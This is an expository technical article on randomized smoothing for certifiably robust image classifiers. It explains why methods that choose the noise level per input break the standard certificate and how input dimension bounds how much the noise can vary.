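# Input-dependent noise in randomized smoothing, and whether pixel distance suits image classifiers

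## Randomized smoothing and the case against a single noise level

Randomized smoothing is a method for making an image classifier provably stable. An ordinary neural network can classify a photograph correctly and then misclassify a slightly altered copy, called an adversarial example, even when a person cannot tell the two apart. Many defences against adversarial examples worked only until someone designed a stronger attack, so some researchers turned to certified defences, which come with a proof that no alteration below a given size can change the answer. In randomized smoothing, a program adds random noise to each of many copies of the image, classifies them and returns the most common class, and the proof is based on this vote.

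Standard randomized smoothing uses the same amount of noise for every image. Some images could tolerate much more noise than others before the vote goes wrong, so from 2020 onwards several groups proposed varying the amount. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) proved that the amount can vary only a little in spaces with as many dimensions as an image has pixel values. Their own rule for choosing the noise also helped less on photographs than on artificial data. They thought one possible reason was that the rule compared images pixel by pixel, since such distances may not match differences in what the images show. They left open whether some other distance would suit images and convolutional networks better.

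### Images as points in space

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. An image from ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, has 150,528 at the usual resolution of 224 by 224. With every value on a scale from 0 to 1, each image is a point in a space of that many dimensions. The pixel distance between two images is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their points: the square root of the sum of the squared differences. (The literature calls it the ℓ2 distance.)

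A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes, and an image's boundary distance is the pixel distance from the image to the nearest such point. Noise would be unnecessary if we could compute this distance for large networks. But exact methods could handle only networks of moderate size, about 100,000 activations, when *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave randomized smoothing the form that most later work uses.

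Their construction starts from any classifier f, the base classifier. From it they build the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, drawn independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise scale σ does not depend on x.

The noise is far larger than the alterations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.25, a typical draw of noise has a length of about 14 in pixel distance, while the certified radii stay below 1. The noise can be this much larger because it spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, so its standard deviation along any single direction, including the one an attacker picks, is only 0.25.

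### The certified radius

Let p_A be the top-class probability, that is, the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every image within pixel distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

of x, provided p_A is above one half. R is the certified radius. The function Φ gives the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a given number, and Φ⁻¹ runs the other way. It takes a probability p and returns the number below which a share p of the draws fall. So Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is about 3.1. With σ = 0.5 and a winning class that takes 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the class takes 99%, the radius is 1.16. (A slightly more general formula also uses the probability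 of the runner-up class. The short one assumes the worst, namely that all the remaining votes go to one rival.)

The proof considers an image x and an altered image x + δ. Their noisy copies form two overlapping clouds of the same shape, with centres a distance ‖δ‖ apart. We know only that the base classifier returns class A on a share p_A of the first cloud, and we need the smallest share of the second cloud on which it could return A. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about telling two distributions apart, shows that the worst-case classifier returns another class exactly where the second cloud is densest relative to the first. Because both clouds have the same σ, that ratio depends only on position along δ, so the worst-case boundary is a plane at right angles to δ. That classifier's share of A votes at x + δ is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds one half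 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The method scales to large networks because it doesn't depend on how the network works inside. R is the largest radius that can be proved from p_A alone, since the flat classifier would change its answer just beyond R. For a particular network, however, the true radius may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere, but the radius from the formula can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

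On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, Cohen and colleagues explain, a change of radius 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. Spread evenly, it would alter each value by between four and five steps in a CIFAR-10 image, and by less than one step in an ImageNet image. The same radius is therefore a weaker guarantee for a larger image. This is partly offset because an image with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the noise scale, and so have twice the certified radius, since averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise.

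### Certification by sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure first classifies a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, to guess the winning class. It then classifies a fresh, much larger batch (100,000 copies in their experiments) and counts how often that class comes up. From the count it computes the Clopper–Pearson lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p_A with a probability of at most α = 0.001. If this bound is above one half, the procedure uses it in place of p_A in the formula and returns the class with its radius. Otherwise it abstains.

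If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the bound is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is just under 1.15.

On 2019 hardware, computing one certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes predicting the radius without most of the sampling, estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a class without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image, and the program abstained on 12% of images because the winning class's lead over the runner-up was too small to trust. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

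Sampling also limits the radius. In the best case, all n copies get the same label. If the true probability of that label were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so we cannot rule out any p for which pⁿ is at least α. The lower bound is therefore α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, that is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. No image can get a radius above about 3.8σ, however far it lies from the decision boundary. With 10,000 copies, the limit drops to about 3.2σ. A million copies would raise it only to about 4.3σ and take ten times as much computation.

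### What one noise scale costs

The usual measure is certified accuracy at radius R, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least R. Cohen and colleagues measured it on the full CIFAR-10 test set for four noise scales. They trained each base classifier on images with the same noise scale as in the vote. The table gives their results in per cent, with the ceiling for each σ added.

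| σ | Ceiling (3.8σ) | R = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.90 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

Each row declines gradually, but the first two then drop to zero at the ceiling. With σ = 0.25, a quarter of the test images still have a certificate at 0.75, and none has one at 1.0. Súkeník and colleagues call this drop a "certified accuracy waterfall". It results from estimating the radius by counting noisy samples. With a flat boundary, the true radius equals the distance to the boundary for any σ, but with σ = 1 the certificate stops growing at a distance of roughly 4. For an image at distance 1 from the boundary, shrinking σ to 0.1 cuts the certificate to 0.38. The ceiling affects images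 far from the boundary, which need a larger σ.

A larger σ lowers accuracy. In the R = 0 column, accuracy falls from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.00. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because heavy noise destroys the detail that distinguishes one class from another. But abstentions contribute more to the loss than wrong answers do. In an evaluation by Súkeník and colleagues, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 47.2% over the same range of σ. Wrong answers rose from 14.8% to 23.8%, while abstentions rose from 3.8% to 29.0%, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the loss. They do not name the dataset for these figures, but it is very probably CIFAR-10, because the accuracies are within about two percentage points of the CIFAR-10 results in the table at all four noise levels.

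The abstentions occur because wider noise reaches into the regions of more classes, which pushes the top class's share below one half. The short formula then cannot certify a radius, even if the top class is well ahead of every other class. Súkeník and colleagues point out that estimating the runner-up's share separately would avoid many of these abstentions. So part of the accuracy loss comes from omitting that estimate for convenience, and could be reduced without varying σ.

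Large noise scales also affect classes unequally. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) studied how smoothing changes the shape of a class region. Suppose a region is surrounded by another class. For a point near the region's edge, wide noise puts most of the noisy copies outside, so the vote goes to the surrounding class and the region shrinks. As σ grows, the region shrinks further and eventually vanishes, which happens at a smaller σ when there are many dimensions. In the version of the theorem that Súkeník and colleagues give, a class whose only region fits inside a ball of radius B loses it at the latest when σ reaches B√K/√N, where K is the number of classes and N the number of dimensions. With the ten classes and 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a region of radius 10 is gone by σ = 0.57.

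On CIFAR-10, Mohapatra and colleagues found that at σ = 0.12 the smoothed classifier correctly labeled 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. At σ = 1.00, it correctly labeled 22% of cats and 68% of ships. Averaged over repeated runs, accuracy on the weakest class fell from 67.8% to 20.8%, and on the strongest from 93.4% to 72.8%. These networks had been trained on noisy images. The gap between classes was wider for a network without such training. At σ = 0.5, its accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the classes but 98% on one.

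The proposed explanation for the growing inequality between classes is that classes such as cat occupy compact regions and classes such as ship occupy open-ended ones. This goes somewhat beyond the measurements. The theorems show that bounded regions shrink, but the CIFAR-10 experiment measured accuracy, not the shapes of regions, and cats were already the hardest class at the lowest noise scale. The inequality does grow, whatever the cause, and that is a reason to keep σ small.

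A larger σ raises the ceiling on the certified radius, but a smaller one is better for accuracy and equal treatment of classes. Mohapatra and colleagues found that the mean certified radius of correctly classified images rose steadily from 0.34 at σ = 0.12 to 1.80 at σ = 3.00. Over all test images, with misclassified ones counted as zero, the mean peaked at about 0.5 for σ between 0.5 and 1.0 and then fell to 0.32.

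### Fixed noise in 2025 and 2026

These measurements, from 2019 to 2022, motivated varying the noise. Smoothing with a single σ has improved a good deal since then, mainly through better base classifiers. The most successful idea is denoised smoothing, in which a second network first removes the noise from each copy and an ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. The certificate holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for the two networks combined. The best denoisers are diffusion models, which learn to recover images from noise and are used in many image generators.

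Denoisers make mistakes, so denoised images can differ from the ones the classifier was trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training the classifier on the noise draws that led to the most harmful mistakes. On a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, their certified accuracy was 69.6% at radius 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5, 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.0. They list 61%, 43%, 32% and 22% for the original 2019 method. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 therefore more than doubled without varying σ between images, and any gain from varying it should be judged against gains of this size.

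Better networks do not remove the ceiling. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested a strong diffusion-based classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per image. With σ = 0.25, it classified 86.6% of images correctly and certified 35.3% at radius 0.75, but it certified none at radius 1.0 because the ceiling of 3.2σ was 0.8. With σ = 1.0, it certified some images beyond radius 2 but classified only 48.0% correctly. On ImageNet, a larger model with σ = 0.5 certified 52.4% of images at radius 1.0, compared with 37% for Cohen and colleagues at the same σ, but it also certified none at radius 2.0.

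The plain method, without a denoiser, performs much as it did in 2019. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues measured it again in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, they got 41.4% at radius 0.5 and 21.8% at radius 1.0, at 9.8 seconds per image. They report 81.1% and 75.2% for their own faster method, but those two figures are hard to compare with the rest because the method replaces the votes on noisy images with samples from an approximation to the network's output, and the confidence bound applies to the approximation.

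Smoothing with one noise scale also remains a standard baseline. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) includes it among its certified defences, with σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and the same rule for abstaining. Critics of smoothing mostly object to aspects other than the fixed σ. For example, *LipNeXt* (2026), which builds networks that are stable by design and need no sampling, criticises the small chance of a false certificate and the thousands of network evaluations for each image.

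### Small noise near the boundary, large noise far from it

The argument for varying the noise is that the best σ differs from image to image. For an image at distance 3 from a flat stretch of boundary, σ = 0.25 gives a certified radius of at most 0.95, less than a third of the true distance. With σ = 1, the winning class takes about 99.87% of the votes, and 100,000 noisy copies are enough to certify a radius of about 2.9.

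For an image at distance 0.2, σ = 1 would also do little harm if the boundary were flat everywhere. The winning class would take 58% of the votes, enough for a certificate of nearly 0.19. But real boundaries bend, and noise this wide puts copies beyond the bend. The correct class can then easily lose its majority, and the smoothed classifier returns the wrong class or abstains. With σ = 0.25, most copies stay close to the image, and the smoothed classifier follows the base classifier more faithfully. The smaller σ also limits how large a certificate can be, but this image's certificate could not be much larger than 0.2 anyway.

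Súkeník and colleagues conclude from this that σ should be small for images close to the decision boundary and large for images far from it. A function σ(x) would replace the single number and assign a noise scale to each input. Such a function improved both accuracy and certified radii on a two-dimensional toy problem, and Sun and colleagues found that the σ that gives the largest radius differs widely between CIFAR-10 images. Applying the rule requires an estimate of the distance to the boundary, and nobody can compute that distance for a large network. It also requires a new certificate, because the flat worst case in the proof of Cohen and colleagues depends on x and x + δ having the same σ.

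## Choosing the noise separately for each test image, and why the usual certificate fails

The first groups to vary the noise searched, for each test image, for the σ that gave the largest certified radius, rather than trying to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) used gradient ascent, moving σ in small steps in whichever direction increased the radius. *Insta-RS* (Chen, Kong and colleagues, 2021) stepped through a list of candidate values, and *Pretrain-to-Finetune Adversarial Training via Sample-wise Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) tried every value on a grid. All three reported better results than fixed noise on CIFAR-10. But rerunning the search on an attacked image can return a different σ, and then the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues no longer applies.

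### The search

For an image x, the quantity to maximise is

R(σ) = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(E_A(σ)) − Φ⁻¹(E_B(σ))).

This is the more general radius formula, with a separate term for the runner-up class B. E_A and E_B are the probabilities the network assigns to classes A and B, averaged over noisy copies of x. Averaging probabilities instead of counting labels makes R change smoothly with σ, so a program can follow its slope. A larger σ increases the first factor but usually narrows the gap between the two classes, so for many images R peaks at an intermediate σ.

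The search by Alfarra and colleagues has these steps:

1. Start with the σ used to train the network.
2. Draw noise with standard deviation 1, multiply it by the current σ and add it to x.
3. Run the network on the result, take its two highest class probabilities and compute R(σ).
4. Compute the slope of R with respect to σ, and change σ by 0.0001 times that slope.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
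6. Certify the image with the final σ in the usual way, with 100,000 fresh noisy copies.

The time per image rose from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 with 900 repetitions, and from 109.5 to 136 seconds on ImageNet with 400 repetitions. Most experiments used a single noisy copy per repetition, which Súkeník and colleagues criticise because the slope then varies greatly from one draw to the next.

They also found that, without explanation, the code treats any top-class probability above 0.98 as 0.98 during the search. While the network is more confident than that, the estimated radius is 2.05σ, so the search raises σ regardless of the image. The final certificate doesn't have this cap, so the search maximises a somewhat different quantity from the reported radius.

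Chen and colleagues use 16 candidate noise levels, from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1, and estimate the radius for each one they test from 500 noisy copies of the image. One search starts at the smallest candidate and moves up, and another starts at the largest and moves down. Each stops when the next candidate would give a smaller radius, and the program keeps the better of the two results. This took 7.6 steps per image on average, compared with 16 for trying every candidate, with almost the same certified accuracy.

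All three groups also changed how they train the network. Wang and colleagues first train it with random noise levels, then find the best σ for each training image by grid search and fine-tune the network with those values. Chen and colleagues adjust the values during training instead. They raise an image's σ if the network classifies the image correctly and a larger σ would increase the radius, and lower it if the network misclassifies the image. By their measurements, assigning noise to the CIFAR-10 training images took 2 hours this way and 33 hours with the grid search.

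### The reported gains

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The middle columns show certified accuracy in per cent, and the last shows the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero.

| Method | R = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ, measured by Alfarra and colleagues | 79.9 | 40.1 | 20.2 | 0.591 |
| Same networks, σ chosen per image | 77.2 | 47.8 | 27.6 | 0.784 |
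| σ chosen per image in training too | 79.8 | 50.4 | 29.1 | 0.764 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5, measured by Chen and colleagues | 66.8 | 45.8 | 24.8 | 0.555 |
| Same network, σ chosen per image | 57.6 | 51.8 | 34.6 | 0.634 |
| Fixed σ = 1, adversarial training | 46.4 | 40.9 | 30.6 | 0.811 |
| *Insta-RS*, adversarial training | 70.1 | 62.6 | 47.8 | 1.087 |
| Wang and colleagues' training, rerun by Chen and colleagues | 50.6 | 49.8 | 43.6 | 1.083 |

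The first three rows are not comparable with the others. For each radius, Alfarra and colleagues report the best result over several training noise levels and, for the searched σ, over several search lengths as well. Chen and colleagues tested single networks on 500 images. Much of the gain in the *Insta-RS* row with adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images) comes from the new training method. Comparing the paired rows that use the same network isolates the effect of choosing σ at test time, which added 6 to 10 percentage points at radii 0.5 and 1.0.

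That choice also lowered accuracy. With the network from Cohen and colleagues, *Insta-RS* raised the average radius by 14% but reduced the share of correctly classified images from 66.8% to 57.6%. On ImageNet the average radius rose by 3%, while accuracy fell from 44% to 32%. The search cannot use the correct label, so it may select a large σ at which a wrong class wins by a wide margin.

The average radius hides such losses because large radii on easy images can make up for them. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) deliberately exploits this with a training method that discards hard images and pushes the top-class probability on easy ones very close to 1. The method reached the best average radius on CIFAR-10 at the time, although it was not designed for general robustness. The certified accuracies are therefore more informative columns, but they also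 depend on the certificate being valid.

### Why the formula does not apply

Write g(x, σ) for the class that wins the vote at x with noise scale σ. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is then

g(x + δ, σ) = g(x, σ) whenever ‖δ‖ < R.

The theorem uses the same σ for the original and perturbed images. A system that searches for σ on each image returns g(x, σ(x)) for the original image x, but g(x + δ, σ(x + δ)) when an attacker submits x + δ. The theorem covers g(x + δ, σ(x)), which the system computes only if the two searches happen to give the same σ.

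The search does not force σ(x + δ) to be close to σ(x). Its result depends on the random draws, the starting value and the number of steps, and R(σ) can have several local peaks. An attacker could pick δ to push the search towards a σ at which another class wins. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a small difference between the two values is enough to void the certificate. Súkeník and colleagues calculate that on CIFAR-10, with a top-class probability of 0.99, no certificate is possible if σ is only 4% smaller at the attacked image.

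The certificate can fail even in two dimensions, as their counterexample shows. The base classifier returns class 1 inside the disc of radius 1 around the origin and class 0 everywhere else. The first point to certify is (50, 0), which lies 49 units from the disc. There, the radius formula gives larger values for larger σ. If the search has raised σ to 20, five or six of 100,000 noisy copies land in the disc. With five, the lower confidence bound for class 0 is 0.99984 and the certified radius is about 72, so the certificate covers the origin.

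When the test point is the origin itself and the search starts at σ = 0.25, about 99.97% of the noisy copies stay inside the disc, so class 1 wins. The formula gives a radius of 0.85, which would grow towards 1 if σ shrank, so the search lowers σ and class 1 keeps winning. (With the 0.98 cap from the code, σ would settle near 0.36, and class 1 would still win.) The origin therefore gets class 1, although it lies within the 72-unit radius around (50, 0) that was certified as class 0.

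The search would not stop at σ = 20 either. At (50, 0), the share of copies that land in the disc peaks at about 15 in 100,000, when σ is about 35. Class 0 therefore never gets less than 99.98% of the votes, so the radius is always at least 3.5σ and grows without limit as σ does. The same growth occurs whenever one class fills most of the space far from the image and keeps its lead under any amount of noise. That class may be wrong. For example, if the search at the origin starts with σ above 0.85, most copies already fall outside the disc. Each increase in σ then gives class 0 more votes, and the system returns the wrong class with an ever larger certificate.

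In practice, σ stays finite because the search stops after a set number of steps. With the published step size and the cap, 900 steps at (50, 0) would raise σ by less than 0.2, so a search starting at 0.25 would never produce a radius near 50. Súkeník and colleagues concede that their example is somewhat extreme. It disproves the general claim that these radii are valid, but it doesn't show how many of the published CIFAR-10 certificates are false. Finding out would require attacking the full system, including the search, within the certified balls.

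### Storing certified balls in memory

In the later version of their paper, published in 2022, Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a memory to the classifier. After each prediction, the system stores the image, its class and its certified ball, which is the set of all points within the certified radius. For each new image, the system runs the search and the usual certification, then compares the result with every stored ball. The result stands unless the new ball overlaps a stored ball of another class. If the new image lies inside such a stored ball, the system returns the stored class instead of the voted one and shrinks the new ball until it fits inside the stored one. If the image lies outside, the system keeps the prediction and shrinks the new ball until the two no longer overlap.

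This makes the certificate true by construction, because once the system has certified an image, it gives every later image within the stored radius the same class. But its answers then depend on the order in which inputs arrive, as the disc example shows. If (50, 0) arrives first and gets a radius of 72, its ball covers the whole disc, so the system can't return class 1 for any later point there. If the origin arrives first, it gets class 1 and a radius of about 0.8, and the radius at (50, 0) shrinks to about 49.2.

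Súkeník and colleagues object that an attacker could exploit this by choosing what to submit first, and that a fair evaluation would have to use the worst possible order. The guarantee also holds only where the memory is available, whereas a certificate from fixed noise holds on every device at any time. Two phones with the same network but separate memories can return different classes for images inside one certified ball, and a face-recognition camera that loses its memory in a restart also loses its earlier certificates. The memory grows with every image, which could be a heavy burden for a system such as a self-driving car.

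Alfarra and colleagues accept that the method depends on the order of the test images and that it needs more memory and computation as the number of stored images grows. They report that order made no difference in their experiments, because they never found overlapping balls with different classes on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They think this is because test images lie very far apart compared with the certified radii, and because images close enough for their balls to overlap would get the same class. They leave a more practical solution to future work.

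Because there were no overlaps, the memory never changed a prediction or a radius, so the published numbers are exactly those of the uncorrected method. The lack of overlaps also provides little evidence about attacks, because the system compared test images only with one another, and an attacked image would lie much closer to its original than any other test image does.

Súkeník and colleagues take this further with a deliberately silly rule that classifies every image with the ordinary network, or with a very small fixed σ, and gives each one a certified radius of 4 without any calculation. They estimate that even balls of radius 4 or 5 around the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would not overlap. The memory would again have nothing to correct, and certified accuracy at radius 4 would equal ordinary accuracy. At σ = 0.12 that is more than 80%, although the usual certificates at that noise level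 never reach a radius of 0.5. When a memory enforces the certified radii, any other number would work as well as σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Alfarra and colleagues argue that if arbitrary radii are too large, many later images will fall inside balls of the wrong class and accuracy will suffer, and if they are too small, the certificates will be of little use. They consider their own radii a better compromise. That may be right for a system that receives a dense stream of similar images, but their experiments cannot support it because no image ever fell into a ball of another class. The arbitrary-radius rule would have easily outperformed theirs on the same test.

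Súkeník and colleagues argue that clashes do not become rarer for larger images. Distances between images grow with the number of pixels, but the noise and the radii must also grow to be useful, so the number of images needed to produce a clash stays roughly the same.

### Frozen and recomputed noise

Chen and colleagues defended their certificate in a different way. They state plainly that they do not claim the deployed system gives the same answer for x and x + δ. Their claim is

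g(x + δ, σ(x)) = g(x, σ(x)) whenever ‖δ‖ < R,

with σ frozen at the value found for x. This is the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applied to one image at a time, and it is correct. They call it "asymmetric robustness", because the guarantee around x uses one noise scale and the guarantee around x + δ uses another. They see no particular benefit in the symmetric version that fixed noise provides.

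Chen and colleagues withdrew the paper in September 2021, saying they would rewrite the text and proofs and add experiments. Súkeník and colleagues had another doubt about the paper, because its text seemed to them to describe certificates without lower confidence bounds.

The symmetric version is useful when a user receives an image that someone may have altered. With fixed noise, certified accuracy at radius R is a lower bound on accuracy when an attacker can move every image by up to R (apart from the small error allowed in sampling).

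With frozen noise, the same figure applies to an attacker who can alter the image but not its σ. This could fit a system in which a trusted party stores a σ for each known item and the program can look it up without relying on the altered image. It doesn't fit an ordinary classifier, which sees only the altered image and has to use it to search for σ. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they could use the original image's σ if they knew an image was an altered version of another, but that they don't know this.

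The frozen guarantee can also start from the received image. If the system chooses σ′ for that image, the unaltered original would get the same class when smoothed with σ′, provided it lies within the radius. But that class may be wrong, even if the σ chosen for the original would have given the right one. The measured accuracy doesn't cover this case, since each test image was classified with its own σ. In the disc example, the frozen guarantee at (50, 0) holds because the origin also gets class 0 with σ = 20. Only about one noisy copy in 800 stays inside the disc. The deployed system still returns class 1 at the origin.

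So the frozen certificate is useful for measuring how far a given image can move before the network's vote changes at that noise level. For security, the user needs a certificate for the classifier that recomputes σ, which the gains in the table do not establish.

A simple certificate of this kind exists when the system picks σ from a short list. If all 16 candidates of *Insta-RS* give the same class at x, and each has a valid radius, then the answer cannot change within the smallest of those radii, whichever candidate the search picks for the attacked image. But the smallest radius is at most the one for σ = 0.25, which sampling limits to 0.95. The guarantee is therefore never better than with fixed noise at σ = 0.25, and it takes 16 times as much sampling. A better guarantee requires ruling out most of the candidates by proving that σ stays the same, or changes very little, for every image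 in the ball.

Wang and colleagues chose the first option. They divide the input space into regions, each with its own σ, and keep every certified ball inside a single region. An attacked image within the ball then gets the same σ as the original, so the formula is valid. But the regions depend on the order in which images arrive, so Súkeník and colleagues raise the same objections about order and restarts that they raise against the memory. Chen and colleagues add that the method assumes access to the unaltered test images, which a deployed system would rarely have.

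## How dimension limits the variation of noise

If a classifier recomputes σ for every image, its certificate has to account for changes in σ inside the certified ball. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, redid the argument of Cohen and colleagues with two noise scales instead of one to work out how much σ can change before the proof fails. The allowed change shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. It is a few per cent for a CIFAR-10 image and well under one per cent for an ImageNet image.

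### The worst-case region

Let x₀ be the image to certify and x₁ = x₀ + δ an altered copy, and let σ₀ and σ₁ be the noise scales that the rule assigns to them. As in the proof for constant noise, the certificate must hold for every base classifier that returns class A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x₀. The worst such classifier returns B, meaning any class other than A, on the largest possible share of the noisy copies of x₁. If that share is less than half, the smoothed classifier returns A at x₁.

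Each point assigned to B uses up part of the allowance 1 − p_A in proportion to the first cloud's density there, and adds to B's share at x₁ in proportion to the second cloud's density. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst-case classifier assigns points to B starting where the ratio of the second density to the first is highest, until the allowance runs out.

The ratio also determines the shape of the region. At a point z, its logarithm is

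N log(σ₀/σ₁) + ‖z − x₀‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x₁‖²/(2σ₁²),

where N is the number of dimensions. If σ₀ and σ₁ are equal, the ‖z‖² terms cancel and the rest is linear in z. The points where the ratio exceeds a threshold then fill one side of a plane, which is the half-space from the proof of Cohen and colleagues. If σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, the squares do not cancel, and the ratio falls off in every direction from a single point. The region B is then an N-dimensional ball with its centre at

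x₀ + δ σ₀²/(σ₀² − σ₁²).

If σ₁ is larger than σ₀, B is everything outside a ball whose centre lies on the far side of x₀ from x₁. Both cases arise because a narrow cloud is denser than a wide one near the middle and less dense far out.

When σ₁ = 0.95σ₀, the centre of the ball is about ten times as far from x₀ as x₁ is. As σ₁ approaches σ₀, the centre moves off to infinity and the ball's surface flattens into the plane used in the constant-noise proof.

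The probability that a noisy copy lands in a ball is harder to compute than for a half-space. For a half-space, only the copy's position along δ matters, and this is a single normal variable, so Φ gives the probability. Whether the copy lands in a ball depends on its distance from the ball's centre, and the square of that distance is a sum of N squares. Divided by σ², this sum would follow the chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom if the noise were centred on the ball's centre. Because the noise is centred on x₀ or x₁ instead, the sum follows the non-central chi-squared distribution, which has an extra parameter for the squared offset. This distribution has no closed formula, but a computer can evaluate it.

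To check one altered image, a program finds the radius at which the ball contains a fraction 1 − p_A of the first cloud, then computes the fraction of the second cloud inside that ball. If that second fraction is below one half, the answer at x₁ is safe.

### Telling noise scales apart by length

The effect of dimension is easiest to see when δ = 0, where x₀ and x₁ are the same image and only the noise scales differ. The two clouds and the worst-case ball then share a centre, and the worst-case classifier's output depends only on the length of the noise.

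In N dimensions the length of the noise averages about σ√N, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2 however large N is. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the average length is 55.4σ and the standard deviation is 0.71σ, or 1.3% of the average. When σ = 0.5, the lengths average 27.7 with a standard deviation of 0.35. When σ is 5% smaller, at 0.475, they average 26.3. These averages are about four standard deviations apart, so one can tell from the length of a single draw which σ produced it, with about 98% accuracy.

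A base classifier might return B for every point within 26.9 of the image and A for every point farther away. With σ = 0.5, 1% of the noisy copies fall inside this ball, so A wins with 99% of the votes and the constant-noise formula gives a certified radius of 1.16. With σ = 0.475, about 95% of the copies fall inside, so B wins even though the image is the same.

Súkeník and colleagues compare this to a statistical test. The noise on each pixel value is one observation from a distribution with standard deviation σ, and a test can detect a small difference in σ from 3,072 observations but not from two. With p_A = 0.99 and δ = 0, σ₁ can be as small as 12% of σ₀ in two dimensions before the worst-case classifier changes the answer. The limit rises to 94% in 784 dimensions, 97% in 3,072, and 99.6% in the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image. A rule that works well on a two-dimensional toy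 problem may therefore be useless for photographs.

### The bound and its values

A formula for the limit follows from the case δ = 0 in a few steps. Take σ₁ smaller than σ₀.

1. Slightly more than half of the second cloud lies within a distance σ₁√N of the image. The worst-case classifier therefore wins if its ball has at least this radius.
2. The ball has at least this radius if the share of the first cloud within σ₁√N is below the allowance 1 − p_A.
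3. A standard estimate for chi-squared tails, the Chernoff bound, puts that share at no more than (z e^(1−z))^(N/2), where z = σ₁²/σ₀².
4. Requiring this to be below 1 − p_A and taking logarithms gives log z + 1 − z < 2 log(1 − p_A)/N.

If the last inequality holds, no certificate is possible. Since log z + 1 − z is always less than −(1 − z)²/2, there is also a simpler version. No certificate is possible if

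σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − p_A)/N)).

For CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.99, −log(0.01) is 4.605. Dividing by 3,072 and taking the square root gives 0.0387, so the bound is √(1 − 2 × 0.0387), or about 0.96. The same calculation for ImageNet gives about 0.995.

These steps compare an image with itself, but the result applies to every altered image. Súkeník and colleagues prove that, for given noise scales, the worst-case share of B never falls as x₁ moves away from x₀, so a certificate that fails at distance zero also fails at every other distance.

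The table gives their thresholds from the more precise inequality in step 4. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The ImageNet row assumes images of 256 by 256 pixels. The last row uses exact chi-squared values instead of the Chernoff bound.

| Smallest possible σ₁/σ₀ | Dimensions | p_A = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
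| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, exact | 3,072 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.961 | 0.952 |

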